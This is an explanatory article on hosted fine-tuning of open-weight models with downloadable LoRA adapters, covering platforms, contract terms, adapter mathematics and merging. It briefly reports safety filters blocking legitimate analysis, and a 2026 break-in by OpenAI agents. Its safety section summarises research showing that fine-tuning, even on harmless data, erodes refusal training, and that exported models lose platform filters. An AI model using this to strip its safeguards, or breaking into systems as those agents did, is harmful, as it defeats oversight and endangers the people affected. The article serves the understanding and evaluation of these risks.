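# Hosted fine-tuning of open-weight models with downloadable adapters

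## Open weights, adapters and hosted fine-tuning

Hosted fine-tuning is a commercial service in which a company trains an existing language model further on a customer's data, using the company's own machines. Some of these companies, called platforms here, work with openly published models and let the customer download the result. This is usually a small file called a LoRA adapter, which the customer can run with a copy of the published model on any suitable computer.

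A retailer with a few years of answered support tickets might find that a general-purpose model drafts passable replies but gets the returns policy wrong and uses the wrong tone. The retailer could pick an open model such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, upload several thousand tickets with the replies its staff wrote, pay for a training run and download the adapter. This is an ordinary use of fine-tuning. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) compares ways of tuning thirteen open models for customer support, including Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 8B.

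The gains can be large for very little money. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models*, a guide for the university's researchers, works through an example in which a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters sorts Reddit posts into ten forums. It got 41% right before tuning and 78% after, and the training cost less than $5. (A much older statistical method got 72% on the same task, so a language model is not always what the job needs.)

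### Weights, safeguards and adapters

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it responds. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos describes such a model as a helper that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on servers that the developer or a partner controls. Customers send requests to those servers through an API, which lets one program use another.

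Developers can put safeguards in a model's weights or outside the model. Before release, most developers train their chat models to decline certain requests, such as those for malware or help with fraud. The effect of this refusal training is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. A serving filter is software around a hosted model that checks requests or answers and can block them. Filters sometimes block legitimate users. When Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI agents in 2026, CBS News reports that safeguards on closed models misclassified its analysis as an attack, and the company turned to open-weight models instead.

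A copy of the weights includes the refusal training but no filter. Cappos says that the company's safeguards are gone with an open-weight model. That is true of filters, but the refusals remain until someone weakens them, intentionally or not.

Fine-tuning is one way of weakening them. It means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, in which each example pairs an input with the answer the customer wants. The training run shifts the weights so that those answers become more probable. The model from which the job starts is the base model, even if it has already had refusal training. (Developers also put "Base" in the names of models that have had none, which causes some confusion.)

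Full fine-tuning can change every weight and leaves the customer with a second model as large as the first. To train an adapter instead, the platform freezes the base model's weights, adds a small set of new ones at certain points inside the model, and trains only those. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, trained adapters that came to between 0.24% and 0.41% of the weights of the models they modified. An adapter file is often a few hundred megabytes and works only with its base model. A platform can also merge the adapter permanently into the base model's weights and provide a full-sized model that runs on its own.

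### Four arrangements

The retailer had four ways to get a model tuned on its tickets. They differ in who trains the model and who runs it afterwards.

| Arrangement | Who trains | Who runs the tuned model | Who decides on a serving filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model tuned through an API | The developer or its partner | The developer or its partner | The developer or its partner |
| Open model tuned and kept on the platform | The platform | The platform | The platform |
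| Open model tuned and exported | The platform | The customer | The customer |
| Open model tuned on the customer's own machines | The customer | The customer | The customer |

With a closed model, the customer uploads data, and the vendor trains the model in its own environment and keeps the tuned weights. The customer gets an address for sending requests. According to *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning* (2026), Amazon and Cohere opened such services in November 2023, and Anthropic's followed a year later through its partner Amazon, for Claude 3 Haiku.

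An open model that stays on the platform gives the customer much the same experience. The customer presses a button, and the platform runs the tuned model on its own servers and charges for the time it runs. Requests and answers pass through those servers, so the platform can filter them. It can also suspend the account.

The platform receives the tickets and runs the training job, but after export the model answers customers on hardware that the platform does not control. The reasons Stanford RCpedia lists for doing this include running at scale without the platform's charges and keeping private material on local machines. It also notes that other researchers can load the same base model and adapter to reproduce a result, which they cannot do with a tuned closed model.

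A customer that fine-tunes a model on its own machines doesn't use a platform. It needs the hardware and someone who can set up the job, but no outsider sees its data. For oversight purposes, this is the natural comparison for exporting an adapter from a hosted platform, because in both cases the customer ends up running a modified open model in private. With export, though, the company running the platform has already had access to the training data and the finished adapter.

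### Why fine-tuning bears on safety

The retailer's tickets contain no dangerous requests, and nobody at the retailer wants a model that answers such requests. One might expect training on tickets about refunds and late parcels to leave the model's refusals unchanged.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found otherwise. They fine-tuned OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, through its API, and Meta's open Llama-2-7b-Chat, both of which had been through extensive refusal training. To test the models, they wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer against the policy from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

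For an ordinary customer, the most important finding is that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used training sets made the models more harmful. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after one pass through a general instruction set, and from 4.5% to 23.9% with another. Llama-2-7b-Chat started near zero and reached 16.1% and 12.1% on the same two sets, and 18.8% on a third that paired text with images. Deliberately training on a very small number of harmful examples raised the rate much further, to around 90% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80% for Llama.

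Both models are now old, and the main Llama figures come from changing all the weights, not from an adapter. The result still changed the debate about open and closed models. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the same researchers, argued that a fine-tuning API brings the risk of a closed model close to that of an open one, since customers can weaken its refusals without seeing the weights. The brief is right about refusals, but it omits that the vendor of a closed model still runs the fine-tuned model and can put a filter in front of it.

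Researchers have not settled why harmless data does this. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget part of its earlier training, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes more specifically that harmless tuning disrupts a mechanism on the model's output side that steers harmful requests towards a refusal. If so, the damage should be recoverable, because the mechanism is disrupted but not erased.

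### Where the finding stands in 2026

The closest recent confirmation comes from Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, a library of repair methods from Lexsi Labs. They trained adapters on harmless data for four newer open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B), using up to five subjects per model, for 16 combinations of model and subject. The share of harmful requests that the models refused, averaged over seven public tests, fell after tuning in 15 of the 16 combinations.

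The fall in refusals varied with the training data and the model. Training on mathematics lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 0 to 5.6 percentage points, and training on general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44. Training on computer code changed Qwen3 4B's rate by only 0.3 points but lowered Llama 3.2 3B's from 78% to 14%. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but the 64-point fall is large enough to be clear from one run.

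A customer who checks only whether the tuned model performs its task could miss all of this. Seth and colleagues also tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 87% to 57.5%.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, comes even closer to the retailer's position. He tuned two open models through a commercial platform, Together AI, and then ran them on a rented server. After training on correct medical advice, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points. The rate for Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, fell by 31 points with the reasoning switched off and by 9 points, which is within the noise, with it switched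 on. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and labels them exploratory. His test had only 35 harmful requests, and he estimates that it could reliably detect changes of about 20 points, so the Llama result is borderline and the larger Qwen result is more reliable.

Published models show the same pattern as laboratory experiments. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compares two released medical models with the Qwen3 models they were built on. The smaller medical model scored 4.50, compared with 5.60 for its Qwen3 original, and the larger scored 4.85, compared with 6.40.

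*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) gives serious reasons not to read too much into any of these numbers. The researchers, working at Canada's National Research Council on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, tuned four Llama and Qwen models on harmless tasks and found that safety could improve or worsen. It tended to get worse early in training and then recover. Qwen3 4B gave unsafe answers to 27% of their test questions before any tuning and to 8.5% after training on school mathematics. One Llama model looked safer than its base on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another.

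Scoring errors account for some of the reported loss of safety. Models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues had trained on multiple-choice questions answered safety questions with little more than a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these replies unsafe. Paramkusham, an independent researcher, found that his scorer missed refusals typed with a curly apostrophe, which made one model's failure rate appear several times higher than it was. After he fixed this, tuning on health, legal and financial data raised compliance with harmful requests by only about 3 points on average in his safety-trained models, which were very small, and by 10 points in the worst case. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues had already reported in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) that trivial changes to the training set-up shift the results by surprising amounts.

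These studies disagree less than they seem to, because Seth and colleagues count refusals, whereas the Canadian group mostly counts unsafe answers. A model can respond to a harmful question without refusing or revealing anything dangerous. Mathematics also did the least damage in the *SafeTune* runs, which fits the mild effects the Canadian group found on narrow tasks with checkable answers. It seems well supported that harmless tuning often weakens refusals, sometimes drastically and by an amount nobody can predict from the training data, but the claim that it always weakens safety is too strong. The retailer would have to test its own adapter to find out how tuning affected its safety, and the milder results may not apply because support tickets are closer to general conversation than to school mathematics.

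If the test goes badly or nobody runs it, but the tuned model stays on the platform, a filter may still catch a dangerous answer that the model would once have refused to give. The platform can also withdraw the model when it learns of the problem. If the retailer has downloaded the adapter, requests no longer pass through the platform's machines, and deleting the hosted copy doesn't affect the retailer's copy. The same is true if a customer wanted the refusals gone from the start. Before the download, the platform chose which customers to accept and which base models to offer, could inspect the data and the finished adapter, and wrote the contract.

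## What platforms let customers download

Some platforms let customers download the models they have tuned, including Together AI, Crusoe and Thinking Machines Lab, which runs the Tinker service. Fireworks AI has a download command, but it has closed its simplest training service to new work and doesn't explain how the command applies to the replacement. Amazon describes running tuned open models only inside its Bedrock service. Snowflake keeps the tuned weights in an environment it manages.

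### Two kinds of interface

Training is a loop. The model processes a batch of examples, and a formula called the loss function turns its errors into a single number. The computer then works out which small change to each trainable weight would lower that number (the gradient), changes the weights accordingly and moves on to the next batch. For the retailer's tickets, the usual loss is

L = −Σ log p(wₜ | the ticket and the reply so far),

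where wₜ is the next piece of the reply that staff actually wrote and p is the probability the model gave it. Lowering L makes replies like the staff's more probable.

Platforms sell access to this loop in two forms. In the simpler one, which most retailers would want, the customer uploads a dataset and the platform runs the loop. At Crusoe, a cloud company, the customer picks a base model, uploads the data, adjusts some preset settings and submits the job, according to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development*.

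In the other form, the customer writes the training loop and the platform supplies the computing power. *Tinker*, Thinking Machines Lab's introduction for developers, describes how this works in its service of the same name. The customer's program runs on an ordinary computer and sends Tinker a batch of examples with a loss function. Tinker computes the gradient on its own machines. The program then tells Tinker to update the adapter, and it can request sample answers from the partly trained model before deciding what to send next.

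A customer who controls the training loop can use reinforcement learning, which doesn't require example answers. The program samples several answers from the model, scores them by the customer's rule, and trains the model towards the answers that scored well. *PunTune 0.6*, by a developer who publishes as aimatey, describes using this method on Tinker to train an adapter that tells dad jokes, at a cost of about $200 across seven scoring rules. The adapter scored 0.456 on the developer's own benchmark, against 0.374 for the base model, and used about a quarter as much text. According to the developer, the model learned to pick one joke and stop, not to be funnier.

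Amazon Bedrock's fine-tuning service falls between the two forms. The customer uploads prompts and writes the function that scores the answers, but Bedrock runs the training loop, according to AWS's *Fine-tune open-weight models using OpenAI-compatible APIs*.

Fireworks AI used to run whole fine-tuning jobs from an uploaded dataset. By late November 2026 it had stopped accepting new jobs of this kind and was directing customers to its Training API, where they write the training loop in Python. Customers can still deploy models they trained under the old service and rerun finished jobs on the new one.

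A platform's training interface doesn't determine whether customers can download the weights. Crusoe has customers upload a dataset and lets them download the weights, while Snowflake lets customers write their own training loops and loss functions but keeps the weights. The interface does affect what data the platform has and when, because an uploaded dataset arrives in full before training starts, while a customer's own loop sends data one batch at a time.

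### Services with a download

Together AI offers the widest choice. When a LoRA job finishes, the customer can download a merged model (the default), the adapter alone, or the raw output of the training run, which the company recommends only for advanced uses. The customer can also download an intermediate checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. The files arrive as a compressed archive, and the customer can load the model with Transformers, a widely used open-source library.

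Together AI warns that it can't host every base model it fine-tunes, so customers can use the results of some jobs only by downloading them. It advises customers to check whether it can host a model before they start training.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found an early dip in safety, so a checkpoint from the middle of a run may be less safe than the finished model. If a platform lets customers download earlier checkpoints, testing only the final adapter could miss safety problems in them.

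Tinker customers choose in their own code when to save a checkpoint, so they can export one from any stage of training. Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints* distinguishes between copies for resuming training, copies for generating answers on Tinker and copies for use elsewhere. For copies to be used elsewhere, Tinker issues a signed link for each file, which is a web address with built-in authorisation that expires after a set time. Downloaded files keep working after the link expires, and the customer can request a new link.

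Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, so customers download an adapter rather than a full model. The example adapter in Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 502*, for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, is about 146 megabytes. Customers who want a merged model can then download the public base model and merge the adapter into it by following Thinking Machines Lab's *Merge into a HuggingFace Model*.

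Tinker also lets owners share a model without exporting it. They can publish a checkpoint inside the service so other Tinker users can load it, and can unpublish it later. The model stays on Tinker's machines, so the platform's controls still apply.

Crusoe returns the tuned weights as safetensors files, a common format for model weights, and tells customers they can take them anywhere. It trains LoRA adapters on Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma, gpt-oss and other model families. Help Net Security reports that Crusoe saves a checkpoint at every step. The publication doesn't say whether customers can download the intermediate checkpoints, or whether the final file is an adapter or a merged model.

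### Services that may keep the weights

Customers can probably download LoRA adapters trained through Fireworks AI's Training API. Each checkpoint saved during LoRA training and used to generate answers contains the full adapter, and the customer can promote it to an ordinary model in their account. Fireworks AI's *firectl model download* describes a command that copies a model from the customer's account to their computer, and lists no restrictions. But Fireworks doesn't describe promoting a checkpoint and then downloading it, and its launch announcement for the API, *Own your intelligence*, describes checkpoints moving directly into Fireworks' own serving system. A customer who depends on export should ask Fireworks first.

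AWS's guide for Bedrock doesn't mention downloading the weights of a tuned model. AWS says customers can "retrieve" intermediate checkpoints, but the stated purpose is to evaluate the model at different stages of training. Once training ends, customers send requests to the tuned model through Bedrock. The guide covers only two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B.

Snowflake is the most explicit that trained weights stay on its platform. Its Cortex Training service, in public preview, can train either an adapter or all of a model's weights. Snowflake says the data, the model weights and the optimizer state (the record that lets training resume) "remain within Snowflake's managed environment". It presents this as a benefit because a company can apply the same access rules to its customer records and to the model trained on them.

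Even if a platform keeps the fine-tuned weights, the customer can repeat the fine-tuning elsewhere, because the customer still has the data and the base model is public.

| Service | Base models | Who writes the training loop | What the customer can export | Stated restrictions | Date of the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Open models, including the Llama and Qwen models that Kaplan tuned | Platform | Merged model, adapter, raw output or intermediate checkpoint | The job must have finished | Undated; live on 26 November 2026 |
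| Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker | Inkling, Nemotron, GLM, Kimi, Qwen, gpt-oss, DeepSeek | Customer | Adapter, from any step the customer saves; the customer does any merging | Links expire; the service terms exclude the company's own models unless it agrees in writing | Undated; live on 19 November 2026. Terms: 10 January 2026 |
| Crusoe, in Help Net Security | Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma, gpt-oss and others | Platform | Weights as safetensors files; adapter or merged model not specified | None stated | 8 July 2026 |
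| Fireworks AI's Training API | Open models, including Kimi and Qwen | Customer | Probably the adapter, through a general download command | None stated | Announcement undated; command live on 2 June 2026 |
| AWS's Bedrock | gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3 32B | Platform; the customer writes the scoring function | No download described | Use through Bedrock | Undated |
| Snowflake's Cortex Training | Qwen, GLM, Nemotron, Gemma, DeepSeek and others | Customer | No download described | Weights stay in Snowflake's environment | Undated |

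### The "Available Weights" clause

A platform may let customers download a file without giving them a right to it. Tinker's contract, Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), gives the company a good deal of discretion over what customers may download.

The Tinker contract divides models into third-party models, the customer's own models and "Company Models", which belong to Thinking Machines. It defines "Available Weights" as the weights of certain open models that existed on the date of the agreement, 10 January 2026, and that the company has specified as available for download. The term also covers any modifications the customer makes to those models on Tinker, so an adapter trained on an eligible Qwen model would qualify. But the company says only that it "may permit" the customer to download Available Weights.

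The weights of Company Models, "now or in the future", do not count as Available Weights unless Thinking Machines expressly agrees otherwise in writing.

In January this exclusion had little practical effect, since Thinking Machines had not yet released a model. It released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), put the full weights on Hugging Face and opened the model for tuning on Tinker the same day. Read literally, the clause excludes adapters trained on Inkling for two reasons: Inkling didn't exist in January, and it belongs to Thinking Machines. This is odd because anyone can download Inkling itself, and elsewhere in the contract the company disclaims ownership of customers' changes to its models.

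Thinking Machines Lab had not fixed this by 10 September. Between June and September it changed "Last Revised Date" to "Last Updated Date" in the clause, but left the date itself and the exclusion unchanged.

Customers export adapters trained on Inkling, such as PunTune 0.6, which anyone can download from Hugging Face. Another published adapter, hemlang's *Inkling Small Hemlock SFT LoRA*, is for the smaller Inkling-Small.

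Thinking Machines' later documents also support export. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which took effect on the day of Inkling's release, sets conditions for downloading and using the company's weights "and any modified version". The policy prevails over the service terms where the two conflict on the use of those weights. When the company announced a successor model in November, it said publicly that customers would be able to download their tuned checkpoints. A customer could reasonably argue that these statements amount to the written agreement that the clause requires. The January date is probably an oversight too, since it would also exclude newer third-party models on Tinker's list, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the company advertises downloads without any such exception. Still, a business that plans to build a product on an Inkling adapter would do well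 to get the permission confirmed in its own contract.

The November announcement also shows a platform deliberately delaying export. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) says that customers could tune the new model on Tinker from 5 November, while its weights were still closed. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing, and to let customers download tuned checkpoints at the same time. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues for staged releases on the grounds that publishing weights is irreversible.

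Customers lost little by waiting for their adapters, because nobody could have run them outside Tinker without the base model. Offering merged models for download would have released the base weights early, since a merged model contains them.

### Why platforms offer export

Platforms that offer downloads market them mainly as a way for customers to own their models. In Help Net Security, Erwan Menard, a senior vice president at Crusoe, promises "the guarantee that your data and weights stay yours". Fireworks titled its launch announcement "Own your intelligence" and tells clients who hire its researchers that "you keep the production-ready model".

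Being able to download an adapter appeals most to companies whose tuned model gives them an advantage over competitors. Fireworks AI cites Factory, a customer that trained two small adapters on a Qwen model to find passwords and similar secrets. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the adapters caught about 70% of real secrets, compared with about 59% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These figures come from the vendor's own advertisement, but they show why a customer might consider an adapter worth keeping.

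Platforms also advertise portability. Crusoe's customers can "deploy anywhere", and Tinker's can run their models with "your inference provider of choice", meaning any company they choose to run the model. Portability may matter more than ownership to an ordinary customer, because platforms drop models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* shows that Tinker retired all its Llama models on 12 June 2026, after which customers could no longer train or run them there. A retailer that had downloaded its Llama adapter could have kept using it with the public Llama weights, but one whose adapter existed only on Tinker would have had to start again on another model.

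Downloading an adapter can save a customer money, mainly on running the model, because training is cheap. Tinker charges by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. If a retailer had 5,000 support tickets of 400 tokens each, one training pass over them would cost about 90 cents on Qwen3-8B, at Thinking Machines Lab's listed price of $0.44 per million tokens, and $64 on Kimi K3.1 Pro, the most expensive model on the list. Running the tuned model is a continuing expense. Together AI bills for a dedicated server by the minute, even when no requests arrive. A customer who can download the adapter can look for a better price elsewhere or use hardware it already owns.

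Platforms would still rather host the model themselves. Crusoe offers one-click deployment, which it says removes "the friction of moving model artifacts between providers". Fireworks says that training and serving on one platform shortens the time between versions. Snowflake, whose announcement doesn't offer a download, competes on price, claiming up to 61% lower cost than rival services based on its own benchmarks. A company such as Crusoe can offer export because many customers will find it easier to stay. If Crusoe withdrew the download for safety reasons, it would lose a selling point, and a customer set on leaving could tune the same public model somewhere else.

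## How an exported adapter runs without the platform

To answer customers with its downloaded adapter, the retailer needs a copy of the base model, a few supporting files and a program that runs the model. For an open-weight model, all of these are public and work without a connection to the platform.

### The LoRA update

Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. The model represents text as lists of numbers, and each layer multiplies those lists by its matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed learning the change to a frozen matrix as the product of two much thinner ones:

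W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W is the base model's matrix, with d rows and k columns, and W′ is the tuned version. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so BA has the same shape as W. The adapter's rank, r, is usually small, and α (alpha) controls how strongly BA changes W. Training adjusts only A and B. Because B starts as all zeros, the model behaves exactly like the base model until the first training step.

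If a customer doesn't choose these settings, Together AI picks a rank suited to the model and makes α twice the rank, so α/r is 2. Here is a rank-1 adapter with that ratio, for a matrix with only two rows and two columns:

```
W   = | 1   2 |        B  = | 0.1 |        A = | 1  -1 |
      | 3   1 |             | 0.2 |

2BA = | 0.2  -0.2 |    W′ = | 1.2  1.8 |
      | 0.4  -0.4 |         | 3.4  0.6 |
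```

The second row of the change, 2BA, is twice the first. A rank-1 adapter can only make changes like this, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. A higher rank allows more varied changes but takes more space. Hu and colleagues suspected that adapting a model to a task needs only a simple change, and they found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, whose matrices had as many as 12,288 rows.

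In this tiny example, A and B together contain four numbers, as many as W, so the adapter is no smaller than W. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072.

### The size of an adapter

An adapter contains r(d + k) numbers for each d × k matrix it covers, so its size depends on the shapes of those matrices. Llama 3.1 8B has seven large matrices in each of its 32 layers. Their shapes follow from the dimensions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report. The model represents each token as 4,096 numbers, which its feed-forward blocks expand to 14,336. Its 32 attention heads each work on 4,096 / 32 = 128 numbers. The heads share 8 sets of keys and values, so the key and value matrices each have 8 × 128 = 1,024 rows.

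| Matrix in each layer | Rows × columns (d × k) | d + k |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 5,120 |
| Value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 5,120 |
| Attention output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Feed-forward gate | 14,336 × 4,096 | 18,432 |
| Feed-forward up | 14,336 × 4,096 | 18,432 |
| Feed-forward down | 4,096 × 14,336 | 18,432 |
| Total | | 81,920 |

A rank-16 adapter on all seven matrices therefore has 81,920 × 32 × 16 = 41,943,040 parameters. At two bytes each, that is about 84 megabytes.

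The same shapes help check the size of the whole model. The seven matrices have about 218 million entries per layer, or 6.98 billion over 32 layers. The two vocabulary tables, which convert text to numbers at the start and back at the end, add 128,000 × 4,096 entries each. The total is about 8.03 billion, which matches the model's name, and the adapter is about 0.5% of that size.

Adapter files differ in size because they cover different matrices and store numbers at different precision. The 146-megabyte example from Thinking Machines Lab has rank 16, like the Llama adapter, but it is larger even though its Qwen model is half the size, because it also covers the vocabulary table and probably uses four bytes per number. Hu and colleagues adapted only the query and value matrices of GPT-3, at rank 4, which produced a 35-megabyte file for a 350-gigabyte model. They estimated that a hundred customised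 versions would take 354 gigabytes as adapters sharing one base model, compared with 35 terabytes as full models.

### What the download contains

Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* describes the layout that most software expects. PEFT is the company's open-source library for adapters. One file contains the A and B matrices. A second, much smaller file contains the configuration: the type of adapter, the matrices it applies to, and usually the rank, α and the name of the base model. PEFT also writes a descriptive text file, which isn't needed to run the model. Tinker labels its matrices differently, so its customers first run a short program that renames them.

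The holder has to supply four more things:

- The exact base weights. For Llama 3.1 8B these come to about 15 gigabytes in four files, according to PaddleNLP's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B Files*.
- The tokenizer, which splits text into the numbered pieces the model works with.
- The chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins.
- An inference engine, the program that loads everything and generates answers. vLLM, SGLang and Hugging Face's Transformers are common free ones.

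Developers normally publish the tokenizer and chat template with the base weights, so the first three items arrive together.

An adapter can load on the wrong base weights without an error. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B both with and without training to follow instructions, and the two versions have matrices of the same shape, so an adapter for one would load on the other. Its changes would then apply to different numbers, and the results would be unpredictable. The configuration file doesn't always identify the exact weights. Hugging Face's example names the base model but leaves the version field empty.

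A customer who trains in stages can end up with an adapter that doesn't fit any public model. Together AI sometimes merges a customer's first adapter into the base weights and trains a second adapter on the result. The second adapter needs those merged weights, which only the customer and the platform have.

A merged download avoids these problems because it includes the base weights. According to Together AI's *Deploy a fine-tuned model*, the archive unpacks into the full weights, the tokenizer files and the configuration. The example listing shows the weights in the older "bin" format. Hugging Face warns that this format has known security weaknesses and recommends safetensors instead.

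### Loading the adapter or merging it

Someone who has the adapter as a separate file can leave it that way or merge it into the base model. If it stays separate, the engine multiplies each input by W, multiplies the same input by A and then B, scales the second result by α/r, and adds the two results. One copy of the base model can then serve many adapters. A retailer could use one adapter for support tickets and another for product descriptions, and switch between them quickly.

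Merging computes W′ once and saves it as a full-sized model. This doesn't require a large machine, because Thinking Machines Lab supplies a tool that merges one file of the base model at a time. Merged models are also faster. *Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Crusoe, found in a single run that a separate adapter added 5.6% to prompt-processing time and 24% to text-generation time. The study doesn't claim that this result holds generally.

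In exact arithmetic both methods give the same answer, because

W′x = Wx + (α/r)BAx

for any input x. Take x = (1, 2) in the small example. The base matrix gives (5, 5), the adapter gives (−0.2, −0.4), and the sum is (4.8, 4.6). Multiplying x by W′ also gives (4.8, 4.6).

However, merging can lose small changes to rounding. Developers often publish weights in BF16, a format that uses two bytes per number and keeps two or three significant digits. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.008 apart, so if a base weight is 1 and the adapter adds 0.003, merging rounds the sum back to 1. Keeping the adapter separate preserves the change, because BF16 values are much closer together near zero.

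These losses are large enough to measure. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained adapters that made two small open models less easily swayed by hints in a question. Merging the adapters into BF16 weights changed the results of 48 out of 51 checkpoints by more than a preset tolerance. Rounding errors can also build up over a long calculation. In *Sol-H3* (2026), a study of faster video generation, merging an adapter into BF16 weights changed how a generated video developed. A retailer should test the version it intends to run, though neither result means that merged models are worse.

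### What quantization changes

Rounding matters much more when the holder has compressed the base model through quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, often four, to save memory. In the 4-bit formats that Li and colleagues studied, a stored value can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, positive or negative. Each block of 16 or 32 weights shares a scale that multiplies these values. If a stored value is 3 and the adapter would raise it to 3.2, a merge that keeps the same scale rounds it back to 3.

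Most of an adapter's changes are small, so a careless merge can wipe out much of the tuning. Li and colleagues tuned a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B to sort bank customers' questions by topic. Its accuracy fell from 93.0% to 55.6% when they merged the adapter in the obvious way, by expanding the weights, adding the adapter and compressing again. Compression methods that reproduced the weights more faithfully tended to do more damage, because the closest 4-bit match to a slightly changed model is usually the original.

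The simplest remedy is to leave the adapter separate. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes how QLoRA, a popular method for tuning compressed models, does this by expanding the 4-bit weights during the calculation and adding the adapter's 16-bit contribution to them. A platform can also prepare an adapter for merging by rounding the weights during training as the merge will. Li and colleagues lost at most 0.2 percentage points of accuracy when they merged adapters trained this way, provided the merging tool used the same rounding rule.

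A retailer that carelessly merges its adapter into a 4-bit model may get a model that behaves much like the untuned base model, both in which requests it refuses and in how it answers questions about the returns policy. Safety tests on the platform's version would then reveal little about the merged model.

### What the file leaves out

On the platform, the tuned model is one part of a larger service. If x is a request, a service that filters both requests and answers returns

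output filter(model(input filter(x)))

Some platforms use only one of these filters, or neither. The exported model returns

model(x)

The download contains the adapter or the merged weights, which determine only the "model" part of the first expression. The platform's filters, logs, usage limits and account checks stay on its servers. Any standing instructions the platform added to every request are also missing. The only safeguard that comes with the model is its refusal training, which the tuning may have changed.

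Meta likewise released Llama Guard 3, a model that checks requests and answers, alongside Llama 3.1 but as a separate download.

The holder can add filters again. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) encourages this and suggests a tool such as Llama Guard, because Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests that users phrase indirectly or as role-play. The model scored 98.6% on one safety test but 78.0% on another that uses adversarial prompts. A retailer with a public chatbot has good reason to add a filter, since an embarrassing answer would appear under its name. But the holder chooses the filter and can switch it off. A holder who sends the adapter to another hosting company gets that company's filters, if it has any.

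### What the holder can do with the matrices

The holder can also change the adapter itself. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, the company's software lets users load, train, switch and delete adapters with a few commands.

Scaling an adapter means multiplying its contribution by a number s:

W′ = W + s(α/r)BA

With s = 1 the model behaves as the platform trained it, and with s = 0 it is the base model. In the small example, s = 0.5 gives a matrix with rows (1.1, 1.9) and (3.2, 0.8), halfway between the base and fully adapted matrices. A retailer might lower s if the model's replies had become too stiff.

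Removing an adapter restores the base model with its original refusals, but also removes any safety training the platform put in the adapter. Once Hugging Face's software has merged an adapter into the base model, it can't separate them. Hu and colleagues point out that someone who still has the adapter's matrices, A and B, can subtract their product from the merged weights, although rounding may leave small differences. Downloading the public base model again is easier.

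The holder can use two or more adapters for the same base model at once by adding their changes to W. This often reduces accuracy because the changes can interfere with each other. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) combined adapters for eight image-recognition tasks and found that the combined model's accuracy dropped as the individual adapters trained for longer, though less so at higher ranks. *Will it Merge?* (2026) examined a large collection of language adapters and found smaller losses on tasks that the base model already did well. A platform's separate tests of two adapters don't show how a model with both will behave.

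The holder can also keep training the adapter. Together AI's service continues training an existing adapter if the new job has the same adapter settings, and otherwise merges it into the base model and starts a new one. A holder can do either off the platform with open-source software. The platform then has no record of the new data, and its earlier checks apply to a version that may no longer be in use.

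### The hardware requirement

An adapter takes up very little memory, so the base model determines what hardware the holder needs. Llama 3.1 8B, at about 15 gigabytes, fits on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which a small business can buy. The largest open models need far more memory. Thinking Machines Lab publishes minimum requirements for Inkling and, in its *Inkling-Small Model Card*, for the smaller version.

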